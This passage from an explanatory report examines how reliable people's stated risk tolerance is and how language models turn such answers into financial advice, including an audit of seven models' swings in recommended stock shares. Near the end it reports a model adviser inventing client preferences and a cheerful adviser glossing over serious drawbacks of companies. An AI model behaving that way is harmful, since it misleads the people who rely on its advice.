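The 1982 study led by Barbara McNeil, mentioned earlier, found a similar effect among patients, doctors and students choosing between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival but carried a risk of dying during the operation. The share choosing radiation was 18% when the figures gave the chance of surviving and 44% when they gave the chance of dying. Doctors showed the effect too, despite their medical training.

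Wording unrelated to gains and losses can also affect people's answers. The original job question asked whether people would leave their current job for a risky one, so someone might have said no just because they disliked change. From 1998, the survey asked people to imagine that allergies forced them to move and that they had to choose between two new jobs. Kimball and colleagues estimate that the original wording lowered stated risk tolerance by about 11%, a modest effect that had disappeared from the raw answers by 2000.

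People can reverse their preference between two bets when they price each one instead of choosing between them. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this in 1971 with pairs of bets like a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90, which are both worth $9 on average. Many people choose the first bet but ask a higher price to sell the second. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the odds, while pricing draws attention to the prize. This complicates measuring a certainty equivalent, because the bet someone prefers should also be the one they value more highly.

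### Noise, change or invention?

One explanation for this variation is random error around a stable trait. People misread questions, get bored or miscalculate, but these errors should cancel out over many answers. The high reliability of Frey's general factor supports this explanation. However, combining several lottery tasks into one score was not much more reliable than using a single task. Random error also would not push most people towards caution after a crash, or towards the certain option when a question mentions lives saved.

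Another explanation is that people's risk tolerance really changes. If so, answers given a few months apart should agree better than answers given years apart, whereas error alone would make both agree equally well. Bagaïni and colleagues found that agreement did decline with time, more for attitudes and habits than for tasks, where agreement was low to begin with.

Economists disagree about what changes. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes* describes an influential argument by George Stigler and Gary Becker that people's tastes stay the same and only their circumstances, such as prices and incomes, differ. A parent with a new baby might refuse a risk they once accepted because they now have more to lose. The Italian results are hard to fit into this account, since customers whose wealth and income were secure also became more cautious.

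A third possibility is that many people have no ready answer and construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. This best explains why the same person looks cautious in a balloon task and bold in a card task, and why people can choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. It also predicts that people will be fairly consistent when asked the same question in the same format, because they will tend to construct the same answer again.

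To separate the three explanations, researchers would need to question the same people several times in one week and again over several years, using different methods and wordings, and record what happened to them in between. If the cause is random error, the errors would vary within the week and average out. If people's risk tolerance really changes, their answers would agree within a week, but a job loss or a crash would shift the results of several methods in the same direction. If people construct their answers, the methods would disagree within the week, and in the same way each time. None of the studies described here did all of this.

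For now, self-ratings seem to reflect mostly a slowly changing trait, with some error. Task results look more like a mixture of error and preferences that people form during the task, with only a small contribution from the trait.

### Are some risk attitudes just mistakes?

Some choices that seem to reflect a person's attitude to risk may come from difficulty working out what an option is worth. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this by asking people to value lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for certain. This mirror pays $2.50, so attitudes to risk can't affect its value.

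People nevertheless made the same kinds of errors with mirrors as with lotteries. Their valuations of mirrors showed something like probability weighting, although there were no probabilities, and something like loss aversion, although nobody could lose. People who showed these patterns more strongly with mirrors also tended to show them more strongly with lotteries. He concluded that much of the behaviour that prospect theory describes comes from mistakes in handling complicated options.

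*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) attributes the close match between valuations of lotteries and mirrors to a confusing experiment. Someone who thinks a mirror is a lottery will naturally value it like one. In that experiment, 75% of the participants had made mistakes on questions checking whether they understood the instructions, and the match came from this group. They were also 5 to 10 times more likely than people in earlier studies to value an option below one that was plainly worse.

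Oprea replied that the link between each person's errors on mirrors and on lotteries was about as strong among participants who made no mistakes in training. Both sides may be partly right, since confusion could explain why the averages matched so closely, while the same shortcuts could still affect how some careful people value lotteries. The comment weakens the claim that the two patterns are equally strong, but it doesn't show that complexity is irrelevant.

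The dispute is mainly about average behaviour, so it doesn't directly explain why one person's answers vary. But it suggests that, before treating a choice as evidence of someone's risk attitude, an interviewer could check whether the person can value a similar option that has no risk.

### Do better questions help?

The simplest improvement is to ask more than one question. If each answer has reliability r and the errors are independent, the average of k answers has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With Bagaïni's averages, three attitude questions would reach about 0.82, and twelve tasks would reach 0.80. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) cites 0.8 as a common standard for a retest after one or two weeks. Extra tasks would probably help less than this formula predicts, because different tasks don't seem to measure the same thing.

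Repeating one question also has limits, because in Kimball's estimates, people's quirks in answering the original job question vary as much as their real attitudes do. Averaging many answers to that question would remove the passing errors, but half the variation in scores would still come from quirks. Several different questions should therefore work better than one repeated question, and they should include both wordings of anything that could be described as either a gain or a loss.

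There is also a trade-off between how steady answers are and how usable they are. Kimball and colleagues criticise a standard American survey question that asks whether people will take "average" or "substantial" financial risks, because each person decides what those words mean. Asking about an exact gamble avoids this problem and gives a number for risk tolerance. But the vaguer kind of question may predict behaviour better. Among the Italian customers, answers to the question about risk and return were clearly related to owning risky assets, while answers to the question about the doors were only weakly related until the researchers dropped the inconsistent ones.

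Other methods try to help people understand the options before they choose. In 2013, Christine Kaufmann, Martin Weber and Emily Haisley found that people who watched simulated returns from a risky fund put more money into it than people who read a numerical description. Those who saw both the simulation and a graph also remembered the expected return and the chance of a loss better. With a "distribution builder", people instead arrange markers on a screen to show the range of retirement incomes they would accept, within a budget that makes safer ranges cost more on average.

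Medical decision aids set out the options, the chances of each outcome and questions about what matters to the patient. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has found that patients who use them know more about their options and judge the chances more accurately. This should reduce the variation in patients' answers that comes from misunderstanding. But a better-informed patient may still become more cautious after a frightening experience, or give a different answer the next time someone asks.

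## What happens to the advice when the same person answers differently?

When a client changes one answer about risk and nothing else, current language models change the share of savings they recommend putting in stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points on average. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, measured this by giving seven models the real answers of people who had been interviewed twice. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers and has not yet been peer-reviewed. The size of the change was measured directly, and the researchers released every reply so that others can check it. Their further claim, that the models react too strongly, depends on several assumptions.

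### The same question in 2007 and 2009

Most of the answers come from the US Federal Reserve's *2007-09 Panel Survey of Consumer Finances*, which went back to 3,862 families it had interviewed before the financial crisis. *Drowning or Weathering the Storm?* (Bricker, Bucks and colleagues, 2015) reports that almost 89% of the eligible families took part again, and that interviewers spoke to the same person whenever they could. Both times they asked how much financial risk the person was willing to take when saving or investing, with four possible answers from no risk to substantial risk.

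In 3,712 of these households, the same person answered both times. Of those people, 41% chose a different answer in 2009, but only 7.5% moved by two or more levels. The correlation between their answers in the two years was 0.47. The average answer moved by only about a tenth of a level, so most of the changes cancelled out.

Some of these people probably had good reasons to change their answer. Bricker and colleagues found that the share of families unwilling to take any financial risk rose by 5 to 6 percentage points in most groups, but by nearly 12 points among families that had fallen furthest in the wealth ranking.

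Bakshi and colleagues therefore also used a retest with no crisis between the two measurements. In the Basel and Berlin study described earlier, 171 people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, and again about six months later. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.57, and 36% of the people changed their rating by at least two points.

### One client, two answers

For the main test, the researchers drew 800 of the American households and described each one to the models as a new client. The description gave the client's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007, followed by the risk question and one answer. The sample prompt describes a 46-year-old with a high school diploma, a household income of $43,000 and $37,000 in financial assets, who is willing to take average risks. The model had to reply with only the percentage to hold in stocks.

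Each model advised every client once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer. For the first 200 clients, the researchers also sent each prompt a second time, unchanged, to measure how much the advice varied by chance. The table shows the average change in recommended stock share, in percentage points.

| Model | All 800 clients | Clients whose answer changed | Same prompt sent twice | For each level the answer moved |
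|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 19.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 | 28.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 | 28.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 | 28.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 | 27.8 |

The averages for all clients are lower because more than half of the clients gave the same answer in both years. Randomness in the models explains little of the change in advice, since repeating the same prompt produced nearly the same advice. Telling the model that it was a fiduciary, letting the client speak in the first person, or asking for a split between stocks, bonds and cash didn't change any model's average swing by more than 2.5 points.

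Ross and Lo's weights couldn't show how large the swing was, but it is clearly large for these seven models, and larger still across the full scale. Bakshi and colleagues described another 100 households eleven times each, once with every rating from 0 to 10. Depending on the model, the recommended share in stocks was 48 to 72 points higher at a rating of 10 than at 0. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 clients, regardless of age or wealth.

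### Is a 30-point swing harmful?

For the 46-year-old with $37,000, a 30-point swing moves $11,100 into or out of stocks. If stocks return 5 percentage points a year more than the alternative, the client with more in stocks earns about $555 a year more on average. If stocks fall by 40%, that client loses $4,440 more.

Neither figure shows that the swing does harm, because that depends on which portfolio suited the client. Bakshi and colleagues don't claim to know the right allocation for any household, and they didn't observe what happened to anyone who followed the advice. They can say that if the client's circumstances and real attitude were the same on both occasions, at least one of the two recommendations was wrong for that client.

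The audit also doesn't show that models advise worse than people, because it didn't test human advisers. The researchers cite a 2026 study by Rumpf and colleagues, in which a model's advice responded to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as advice from people did. That suggests human advisers would have a smaller swing, but a smaller swing doesn't necessarily mean better advice, since an adviser who recommends 50% in stocks to everyone has no swing at all.

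Real portfolios are also a poor standard for judging the models' response, because many households leave their investments alone for years, whatever they think about risk. Other things being equal, households whose answers differed by one level differed by 10.4 percentage points in the share of their portfolio held in stocks, roughly a third to a half of the models' response.

### How much of an answer to believe

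Advice should change somewhat when a client's answers do, because the client's willingness to take risk should affect it. To estimate how much it should change, Bakshi and colleagues use a formula from psychological testing theory. The formula treats an answer as the person's real attitude plus random error, and estimates how much of an unusual answer is likely to reflect that attitude.

If the reliability is 0.47, then 47% of the variation in people's answers comes from real differences in attitude and 53% from random error. Age, income, education and wealth together predict 21% of the variation. All of that must come from attitude, because random error is unrelated to those facts. The remaining 79% is made up of 26 percentage points of attitude and 53 of error. So when a client's answer differs from what the facts suggest, only 26/79 of the difference, about a third, is likely to be real.

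In symbols, with r for the reliability and R² for the share of the variation that the facts predict, the discount is

λ* = (r − R²)/(1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33.

(The paper writes r as ρ and this discount as plain λ, the usual symbols for risk aversion and loss aversion. It keeps λ* for a variant that doesn't assume equal steps between the four answers, which comes out at 0.40.)

If the facts about a client suggest level 2 on the four-level scale but the client answers level 3, the best estimate of that client's attitude is 2.33. A model that normally moves its advice by 28 points per level, as several of these do, should therefore move it by only about 9 points for this client.

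That calculation assumes the 28 points are the model's response to a client's real attitude. But a model might already have discounted the client's answer, in which case its full response would be larger than 28. To test this, the researchers told the models that answers to this question are very reliable, which should make a model that had been discounting follow the answer more closely. If the models had been discounting as much as the formula requires, their normal response would have been 33% of their response with the note. It was 96 to 100% for five of the seven models, 89% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so those last two may discount a little.

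By this standard, the models' swings were 2.4 to 3.3 times too large. The figure rests on five assumptions:

- Each answer is the person's real attitude plus an error that is unrelated to the attitude.
- The error is also unrelated to the person's age, income and other facts.
- The model's advice moves in a straight line as the answer and the facts change.
- The correlation between the two years measures the reliability of the answer, which means that people's real attitudes didn't change in between.
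- A model that has read the "very reliable" note responds to the answer exactly as it would respond to the person's real attitude.

The last one is the hardest to check. The excess would be smaller than it looks if a model ignored the note and kept discounting, and larger if it took the note as a request to follow the answer more closely than it otherwise would. Most of the result also comes from the formula, because any model that ignored the note would score about 3 (1 divided by 0.33), and the models' behaviour determines only how far the score falls below that.

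### If the answers are more reliable than they look

The fourth assumption is almost certainly false for the years 2007 to 2009, when some people lost homes, jobs or much of their savings. If part of the change was real, the answers were more reliable than 0.47 and the models should discount them less. The audit also paired each 2009 answer with the client's 2007 finances, so a client who had become cautious after losing half their wealth would seem to have changed their mind for no reason.

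The next table repeats the calculation for higher reliabilities. The third column is for a model that normally moves by 28 points per level, and the last column gives the range Bakshi and colleagues report across the seven models.

| Reliability | Discount (λ*) | Justified move per level | Actual swing compared with the justified one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (2007 to 2009) | 0.33 | 9 points | 2.4 to 3.3 times |
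| 0.57 (six-month retest) | 0.46 | 13 points | 1.8 to 2.4 times |
| 0.68 (average of attitude questions in the same laboratory study) | 0.59 | 17 points | 1.4 to 1.8 times |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 21 points | 1.1 to 1.5 times |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 is no longer clearly above the standard at 0.8, but the other six models still are. The researchers have not seen a value that high for any single question.

The middle rows seem the most realistic. Bagaïni and colleagues put the average reliability of attitude questions at 0.61, which would make the swings roughly 1.6 to 2.2 times too large. But that average covers many different questions, and a vague four-level item may well be less reliable than most. These models probably give too much weight to a single answer, but nobody yet knows how much too much.

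### Why younger clients see larger swings

Clients under 40 had an average swing of 20.4 points, compared with 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. Younger clients changed their answers more often, with 53% of eligible households under 40 doing so against 34% of the older group. Each extra point on the 0-to-10 scale also raised the recommended stock share more for clients under 40 (8.4 percentage points) than for those 60 and over (5.2), because the models limit how much stock they recommend to older people. At a rating of 10, they recommended 85% stock to young clients and 55% to older ones.

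Poorer households also had larger swings, at 17.1 points for the bottom third by net worth and 11.2 for the top third. Most of that gap disappeared when Bakshi and colleagues accounted for age, income and education, since the poorer households were younger. The sample leaves out anyone with less than $5,000 in financial assets, so the results don't cover the poorest.

A large swing in percentage points can be a small one in dollars. A 20-point swing on a young client's $15,000 is $3,000, while a 10-point swing on a retiree's $300,000 is $30,000. But if the young client keeps following inconsistent advice as their savings grow, the amounts at stake will grow too.

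### Warning the model

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that the answer is unreliable. Bakshi and colleagues added a note that about 4 in 10 people choose a different statement when they answer the question again a couple of years later. The average swing then fell by 4.0 to 8.7 points in six of the seven models. Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell from 11.2 to 5.2, close to the 4.6 that the discount would give. GPT-6.1 Sol's fell by only 1.4.

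With the warning, clients who had said they were unwilling to take any financial risk got an average recommendation of 22% in stocks, up from 4%. Clients who were most willing to take risks (the top two levels) got 6 to 8 points less in stocks than before. The formula would have moved each client towards the attitude that their age, income and wealth suggest, changing the average recommendation by only about 2 points. The models instead moved everyone towards a generic middle portfolio. If a client really does want no risk, the warning, which they never saw, would put another 18% of their savings in stocks.

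The side effect was worse when the model had little other information about the client. The profiles from the laboratory study contained hardly anything besides the risk rating, and with a similar note, Claude Haiku 5.5 raised its recommendation by 25 points for people who had rated themselves 0, 1 or 2.

### Asking more questions about money

By the averaging formula in the previous section, three equally good questions would raise the reliability from 0.47 to about 0.73. Bakshi and colleagues tried something similar by adding three answers from the laboratory study, on how likely the person would be to invest 10% of their income in a growth fund, 5% in a conservative stock and 10% in government bonds.

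The extra answers reduced the swing by 1.5 to 5.4 points, but they also made different clients' portfolios more alike. To separate the two effects, the researchers divided each model's swing by the spread of its advice across clients. This ratio should fall if the extra answers make advice steadier without making it less personal. It fell slightly for Mistral Large 4 and didn't change detectably for the other six models. The extra answers also made the advice more cautious, lowering the average stock share by 6 to 12 points.

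This doesn't show that a good questionnaire would fail. The three items are about particular products, and someone can dislike government bonds for reasons that have little to do with risk. The researchers didn't test a set of questions designed to measure the same attitude.

### Asking the client what changed

Both of those remedies treat every client alike, so they can't distinguish a client who misread the question from one who has changed their mind. A human adviser who noticed that the answers differed could ask the client why.

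Bakshi and colleagues tested this with 200 of the households, using each client's 2007 answer as the previous one. In one scenario the client repeats that answer, and in the other two today's answer differs by one level. The adviser asks which statement describes the client's current willingness to take risk, and whether any difference reflects a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. In one of the scenarios with a different answer, the client says they misunderstood and the old answer still holds, while in the other they say they reconsidered and deliberately changed their answer.

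A good adviser would leave the first client's portfolio alone and adjust the second client's. The table shows how many percentage points the models moved the stock share on average.

| What the model does | The client made a mistake | The client confirms the change |
|---|---|---|
| Advises at once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Advises at once, after the warning | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Advises after the question and reply | 1.9 | 36.8 |

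The warning halved the models' response to both mistakes and real changes. The question removed almost all of the response to mistakes and kept the response to real changes. It worked for every model, and almost as well when the researchers put the question and the reply into a single prompt. The benefit therefore came from the information in the reply, and the back-and-forth added little.

But the researchers wrote the replies and made them as clear as possible. The client who had made a mistake repeated the correct statement word for word, so the model only had to read it. None of the scripted clients chose "uncertainty", which may be the most honest answer for many real people. If people partly construct their attitude when asked, they may not know whether they have changed their mind.

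A confident reply can be wrong. Someone frightened by last week's market fall might sincerely say their new caution is deliberate, then regret it a month later. The models would then move that person's portfolio by the full 37 points. The method also needs a record of the earlier answer, which a chatbot without memory of past conversations doesn't have.

### Would a chatbot think to ask?

In the clarification test, the researchers supplied the question, but language models seem to rarely ask such questions on their own. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. "Who was the president?", for example, has no single answer unless the user gives a year. Most models recognised many of the ambiguous questions when asked directly whether they were ambiguous. But when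 simply asked to answer, even the model that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards models for answers that people find helpful, so models learn to answer even when they could detect a problem with the question. Newer models may behave differently, and it is more natural to ask questions in response to a request for financial advice than in response to trivia. Every client in the audit came with a risk answer, but most of the people Choukhmane and colleagues surveyed didn't mention risk preference, so a chatbot that doesn't ask about it often has to guess.

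### Finding out preferences in conversation

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested what happens when real people answer a model's questions. They recruited 64 people at a university and used data from 60. Each participant read a 150-to-200-word description of an imaginary investor and played that person in a conversation with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The questions continued until the model rated its information as sufficient, which typically took about five minutes. The researchers then checked how many of the investor's three main preferences the model had identified.

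The model identified 70% of investors' preferences on average, against 85% for a human expert. It did as well as the expert for an investor who wanted growth, and nearly as well for one who wanted steady income. For the risk-taking investor, it got only 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the expert got 89%. The human figures are rough because the expert spoke to only three people for each type of investor. With three preferences per person, 89% is eight out of nine.

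The risk-taking profile was also the most technical, so the model's trouble with it may not mean that it couldn't recognise a taste for risk. This investor wanted undervalued companies in cyclical industries, which do well or badly with the wider economy. Some participants confused value stocks with growth stocks, or cyclical industries with stable ones. The model made matters worse by inventing preferences, especially when people were unsure or contradicted themselves. The scripted clients in the audit were never unsure and did not contradict themselves.

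After the interview, participants discussed four companies with the model and ranked them as investments for the character they were playing. Takayanagi and colleagues measured the correlation between each ranking and an expert's, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The average correlation was 0.11 when the model had no information about the investor. It was 0.48 when the model had correctly identified more than half of the investor's preferences, and −0.23 when it had identified half or fewer.

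The researchers conclude that a model with the wrong profile steers people towards unsuitable investments. That may be true, but the experiment can't separate the effect of a wrong profile from the effect of participants misunderstanding their character. Participants who misunderstood it would probably have given the model wrong answers and also ranked the companies badly without its help.

Participants didn't seem to notice whether the adviser knew their preferences. They rated both the personalised and the impersonal version about 5.7 out of 7 for understanding their needs. In a separate comparison of two personalities, they were more willing to use a cheerful, extroverted adviser than a careful, less confident one, but their rankings matched the expert's less closely after talking to the extroverted one (0.12 against 0.26). With about 30 participants, that difference could be due to chance.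 The extroverted adviser used more positive language, and the researchers found that it tended to overlook serious drawbacks of the companies it discussed.

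## Is there a true risk tolerance for a setting to record?

A risk setting is any standing instruction about risk, such as a slider, a questionnaire score or a saved preference for "moderate" advice. The estimate that models overreact to a client's answer assumes that the answer reflects a real attitude plus some error. If there is no real attitude behind the answer, a setting can't be right or wrong about it. People can probably be ranked roughly by risk tolerance, but how much risk a given rank means in dollars depends heavily on how someone asks. Even if a user always gives the same answer, a model still has to interpret it in each case.

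### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about risk settings can argue as follows:

1. A setting records a user's attitude to risk only if the attitude exists apart from the way the setting asks for it.
2. People's answers vary with the wording, the occasion and the area of life.
3. So a setting produces an attitude instead of recording one.

Varying answers alone don't show that a person has no true risk tolerance. Readings from a cheap bathroom scale also vary, even though the person standing on it has a definite weight. The sceptic also has to argue that none of the answers is more correct than the others.

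Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, defend a claim of this kind with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. Other students, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups went home with either a mug or some cash, so the difference looks irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Risk attitudes raise the same problem. The Italian bank customers accepted much smaller sure sums after the 2008 crash than before it, and neither amount is obviously the mistake.

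Some inconsistencies are easier to resolve. Infante and colleagues accept that a household has made a mistake if it buys the same electricity on a more expensive tariff, because the options can be ranked objectively by price. An adviser can likewise correct an investor who has misread a fund's fee or misunderstood the odds. But once the investor has the facts right, there is no objective ranking of how cautious to be.

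Many behavioural economists try to find a person's true preferences by "preference purification", which means working out what the person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. Infante and colleagues object that this assumes a rational agent inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how the inner agent thinks. The objection seems especially strong for risk. An investor with full information and perfect reasoning would know the odds and the consequences, but not how much average return to give up for certainty. Requiring the investor's choices to be consistent doesn't determine that amount either. Someone with the typical Allais preferences has to change one of them to satisfy expected utility theory, but they could change either one, and which they change determines whether they become consistently cautious or consistently bold.

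*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that the main approaches differ in the principle they use to infer what is good for people. Some assume that what is good for a person can't depend on context, and others that the person's own choices are authoritative. An adviser can't fully respect both principles when a client chooses differently in different contexts.

### A trait without units

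People do differ in lasting ways, as the stable general factor in the Basel and Berlin study suggests, so the sceptic goes too far. But a trait like this gives only a ranking. An adviser who knows that a client is bolder than 70% of people still can't work out how much the client should hold in stocks unless someone decides how much an average person should hold. Experiments can't easily show what that average should be, because the same group of people looked cautious in a task that involved inflating balloons and mostly bold in one that involved turning over cards.

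*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) proposes asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, sorting them into five classes, and matching each class with a type of behaviour. In its example, an assistant that plans international trips would get people to the airport six hours early if they answer 0 or 1, three hours early if they answer 4 to 6, and one hour early if they answer 9 or 10. The developer decides how many hours each rating stands for, so a traveller who answers 7 instead of 6 loses an hour of spare time without having expressed a view about hours. The assistant could adjust later as it observes what the traveller does.

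### A setting as a decision

A setting can be legitimate even if it doesn't record an existing risk tolerance. Someone who resolves to keep six months' expenses in cash is deciding how to handle money from now on, not reporting a fact about themselves, and the decision counts even if they might have said five months on another day. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, describes a suggestion by Murray and Buchak that risk attitudes are resolutions of this kind, about how much weight to give to better and worse outcomes. If so, the sceptic may be right that a setting creates an attitude, but that is no objection to using the setting.

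This reply works only if the user knows they are making a decision and has some idea of its consequences. Someone who clicks "moderate" to get past a sign-up screen has hardly settled how much risk they want to take.

Thoma also doubts that one person's resolution binds anyone else. People have reason to keep to their plans because doing so helps them govern their own lives, and it is unclear why that reason should apply to somebody acting for them. But a person who agrees to act as someone's proxy does seem to take on an obligation to follow explicit instructions. So a model has a stronger reason to follow a setting the user deliberately chose than an attitude it inferred from how the user writes.

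The user must also be able to revise the decision, since they might lose a job or have a baby. But a setting that changes instantly doesn't protect them from panicking in a falling market. A waiting period before large changes might help, if the user could skip it when their circumstances had changed. None of the experiments described so far tested a waiting period.

### Wanting to be bolder than you are

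People can also hold several attitudes to risk and prefer one of them. In *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, Makins (2023) imagines a patient who always chooses the safe treatment but regrets never taking the risks that some benefits require, and another who habitually gambles with their health but wishes they didn't. He argues that doctors should follow the attitude these patients endorse on reflection rather than copy their habits.

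Doctors defer to patients' values partly out of respect for autonomy and partly because people tend to know what is good for them. Makins argues that both reasons also apply to attitudes towards risk, and apply most strongly to those a person has thought about and accepted. When a smoker is trying to quit, their craving for a cigarette is poor evidence of what would benefit them.

The idea could help an adviser whose client has given conflicting answers. If a client chose "substantial risk" one year and "no risk" two years later, the adviser could ask which answer the client would want to guide decisions the next time markets fall. It could also help when a client's words and actions conflict. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite an experiment by Holt and Laury, which found that people were more cautious with real payoffs than with hypothetical ones, and underestimated how cautious they would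 be when the stakes were high. A user who sets a bold attitude before investing any money may therefore be less bold afterwards. They might still want the adviser to hold them to the earlier setting, or decide they had misjudged themselves.

But it is hard to check what someone would endorse on reflection. A person can also question the attitude they endorse, and there is no obvious place to stop. An adviser might use the idea to overrule a cautious client by claiming that the client secretly wishes to be bolder. *Autonomy requires more curiosity less deference to risk* (2023) argues that weighing patients' different levels of risk preference is difficult in practice and may be ethically fraught, especially in mental health care. For instance, a patient might endorse an attitude during a manic episode and reject it after recovering. The studies of stability didn't ask people which attitude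 they wanted to have, so answers to that question may vary with wording and mood as much as the others do.

None of the three replies fully answers the sceptic, but together they support two uses for a setting. It can record roughly how a person's risk tolerance compares with other people's, and it can carry out a decision about how much risk to take. It can't uncover an exact level of risk tolerance that the person already had.

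### Two models, one setting

Even when a user has firmly chosen "moderate", a model still has to turn the word into advice. In a Charles Schwab table that Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce, the conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios hold 30%, 60% and 80% in stocks, and their largest losses between 1970 and 2014 would have been 14.0%, 32.3% and 44.4% respectively. In the private-banking advisers' seven-portfolio menu, described in an earlier section, the middle choice has only a little over half in stocks. A broker could just as easily offer portfolios with 20%, 40% and 60% in stocks and call the middle one moderate.

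Agreeing on a number doesn't solve the problem. For example, suppose a household takes home $60,000 a year and spends $25,000 on essentials other than its mortgage. A fixed-rate mortgage would cost $24,000 a year. A variable one would be equally likely to cost $18,000 or $28,000, which is $1,000 less on average. Two models both interpret "moderate" as constant relative risk aversion with ρ = 2, but they apply it to different measures of the household's money.

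One model is based on what the household has left after paying the mortgage and other essentials. The fixed rate leaves $11,000, and the variable rate leaves either $17,000 or $7,000, with equal probability. At ρ = 2, the certainty equivalent of two equally likely amounts is twice their product divided by their sum, which here is about $9,900. This is less than $11,000, so the model recommends the fixed rate.

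The other model uses take-home pay after the mortgage, which is $36,000 with the fixed rate and either $42,000 or $32,000 with the variable rate. The variable rate has a certainty equivalent of about $36,300, so this model recommends it. Both models used the same facts and the same ρ.

The table adds three more ways to read the setting. The last two treat "moderate" as loss aversion with λ = 2.

| What the model counts | Value of fixed rate | Value of variable rate | Advice |
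|---|---|---|---|
| Money left after essentials, one year | $11,000 | $9,900 | Fixed |
| Pay left after the mortgage, one year | $36,000 | $36,300 | Variable |
| Money left after essentials, five years | $55,000 | $57,800 | Variable |
| Gains and losses compared with the fixed payment | $0 | −$1,000 | Fixed |
| Gains and losses compared with a current payment of $28,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 | Variable |

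The five-year row assumes that the variable rate is equally likely to be high or low each year, whatever it was the year before, so good and bad years tend to offset each other. In practice, interest rates often stay high or low for several years. If a single coin flip set the rate for all five years, the variable mortgage would be worth about $49,600 and the advice would switch back to the fixed rate.

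### Do finer settings help?

A developer could add separate settings for the time horizon, the reference point and the kind of money that counts. Each would remove one source of disagreement between the two models, but the user would have to answer another question, with its own wording and default. Many users wouldn't know how to answer. Someone who has never thought about whether to measure a mortgage against their pay or their spare cash probably has no settled view on it.

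Making the scale finer helps even less. If people's answers on a dial from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 20 points, and the retest correlation were 0.57, as in the earlier six-month comparison, the change in a person's answer between two sittings would have a standard deviation of about 18.5 points. The difference between 62 and 65 would mean almost nothing. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that finely calibrated profiles tend to fit the noise in people's answers, and recommend broad categories, measured separately for areas such as health and finance.

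A concrete limit leaves less to interpret. If the user instructs both models never to leave the household with less than $8,000 a year after essentials, both must recommend the fixed rate, because the variable one could leave $7,000. But this limit doesn't help in choosing a medical treatment, whereas "moderate" is vague enough to apply to almost any decision. Users therefore have to either leave a general setting for the model to interpret or give a specific one for each kind of decision.

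### Should advice follow the average?

A user never specifies everything a decision requires, so someone's attitude to risk has to settle the rest. In an example from Thoma, a patient can choose between a treatment that will certainly shorten their life by two years and one that has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it. The patient values every year equally. With the risky treatment the patient loses 1.8 years on average, so a risk-neutral adviser recommends it.

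Risk neutrality makes most sense for people who face many similar decisions. Compared with the fixed mortgage, the variable one is like an even chance of gaining $6,000 or losing $4,000. Someone who takes one such risk has a 50% chance of ending up behind. With 20 independent risks like this, the chance falls to 13%, and with 100 it is under 2%. Clatterbuck and colleagues make a similar point about retirement savings, where choosing the safe investment every time will very probably leave someone with much less money.

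There is also a case for risk neutrality if people care only about results. On that view, an attitude to risk is just a strategy for getting what they want, and an adviser with a better strategy should use it. Similarly, health economists often maximise the expected number of healthy years without asking how patients feel about risk.

But the patient in Thoma's example makes the choice only once and may have no later gains to make up for 18 lost years. Many financial risks also aren't independent, since most stocks fall together in a crash. Clatterbuck and colleagues show how much an average can leave out by comparing two bets on a fair coin. One wins 10 or loses 1, and the other wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, so a risk-neutral adviser would have no reason to prefer either, even if the numbers measure how much the outcomes matter to the person rather than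 amounts of money.

### Playing safe with other people's lives

Buchak, whose theory gives extra weight to bad outcomes, thinks advisers should be cautious when they don't know a person's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote her principle that someone choosing for another person should then assume the most risk-avoidant attitude "within reason". She gives the example of a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver would need the passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but not to repair the belts and arrive late, even if it turns out that everyone would rather have gone without.

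The example is persuasive because a late pickup does little harm. The cautious choice can cost much more in the earlier job example, where an adviser with ρ = 2 would take a sure $35,000 over the start-up and one with ρ = 5 would take even $24,000. Someone has to decide what counts as "within reason", and that decision could cost the user more than $10,000 a year.

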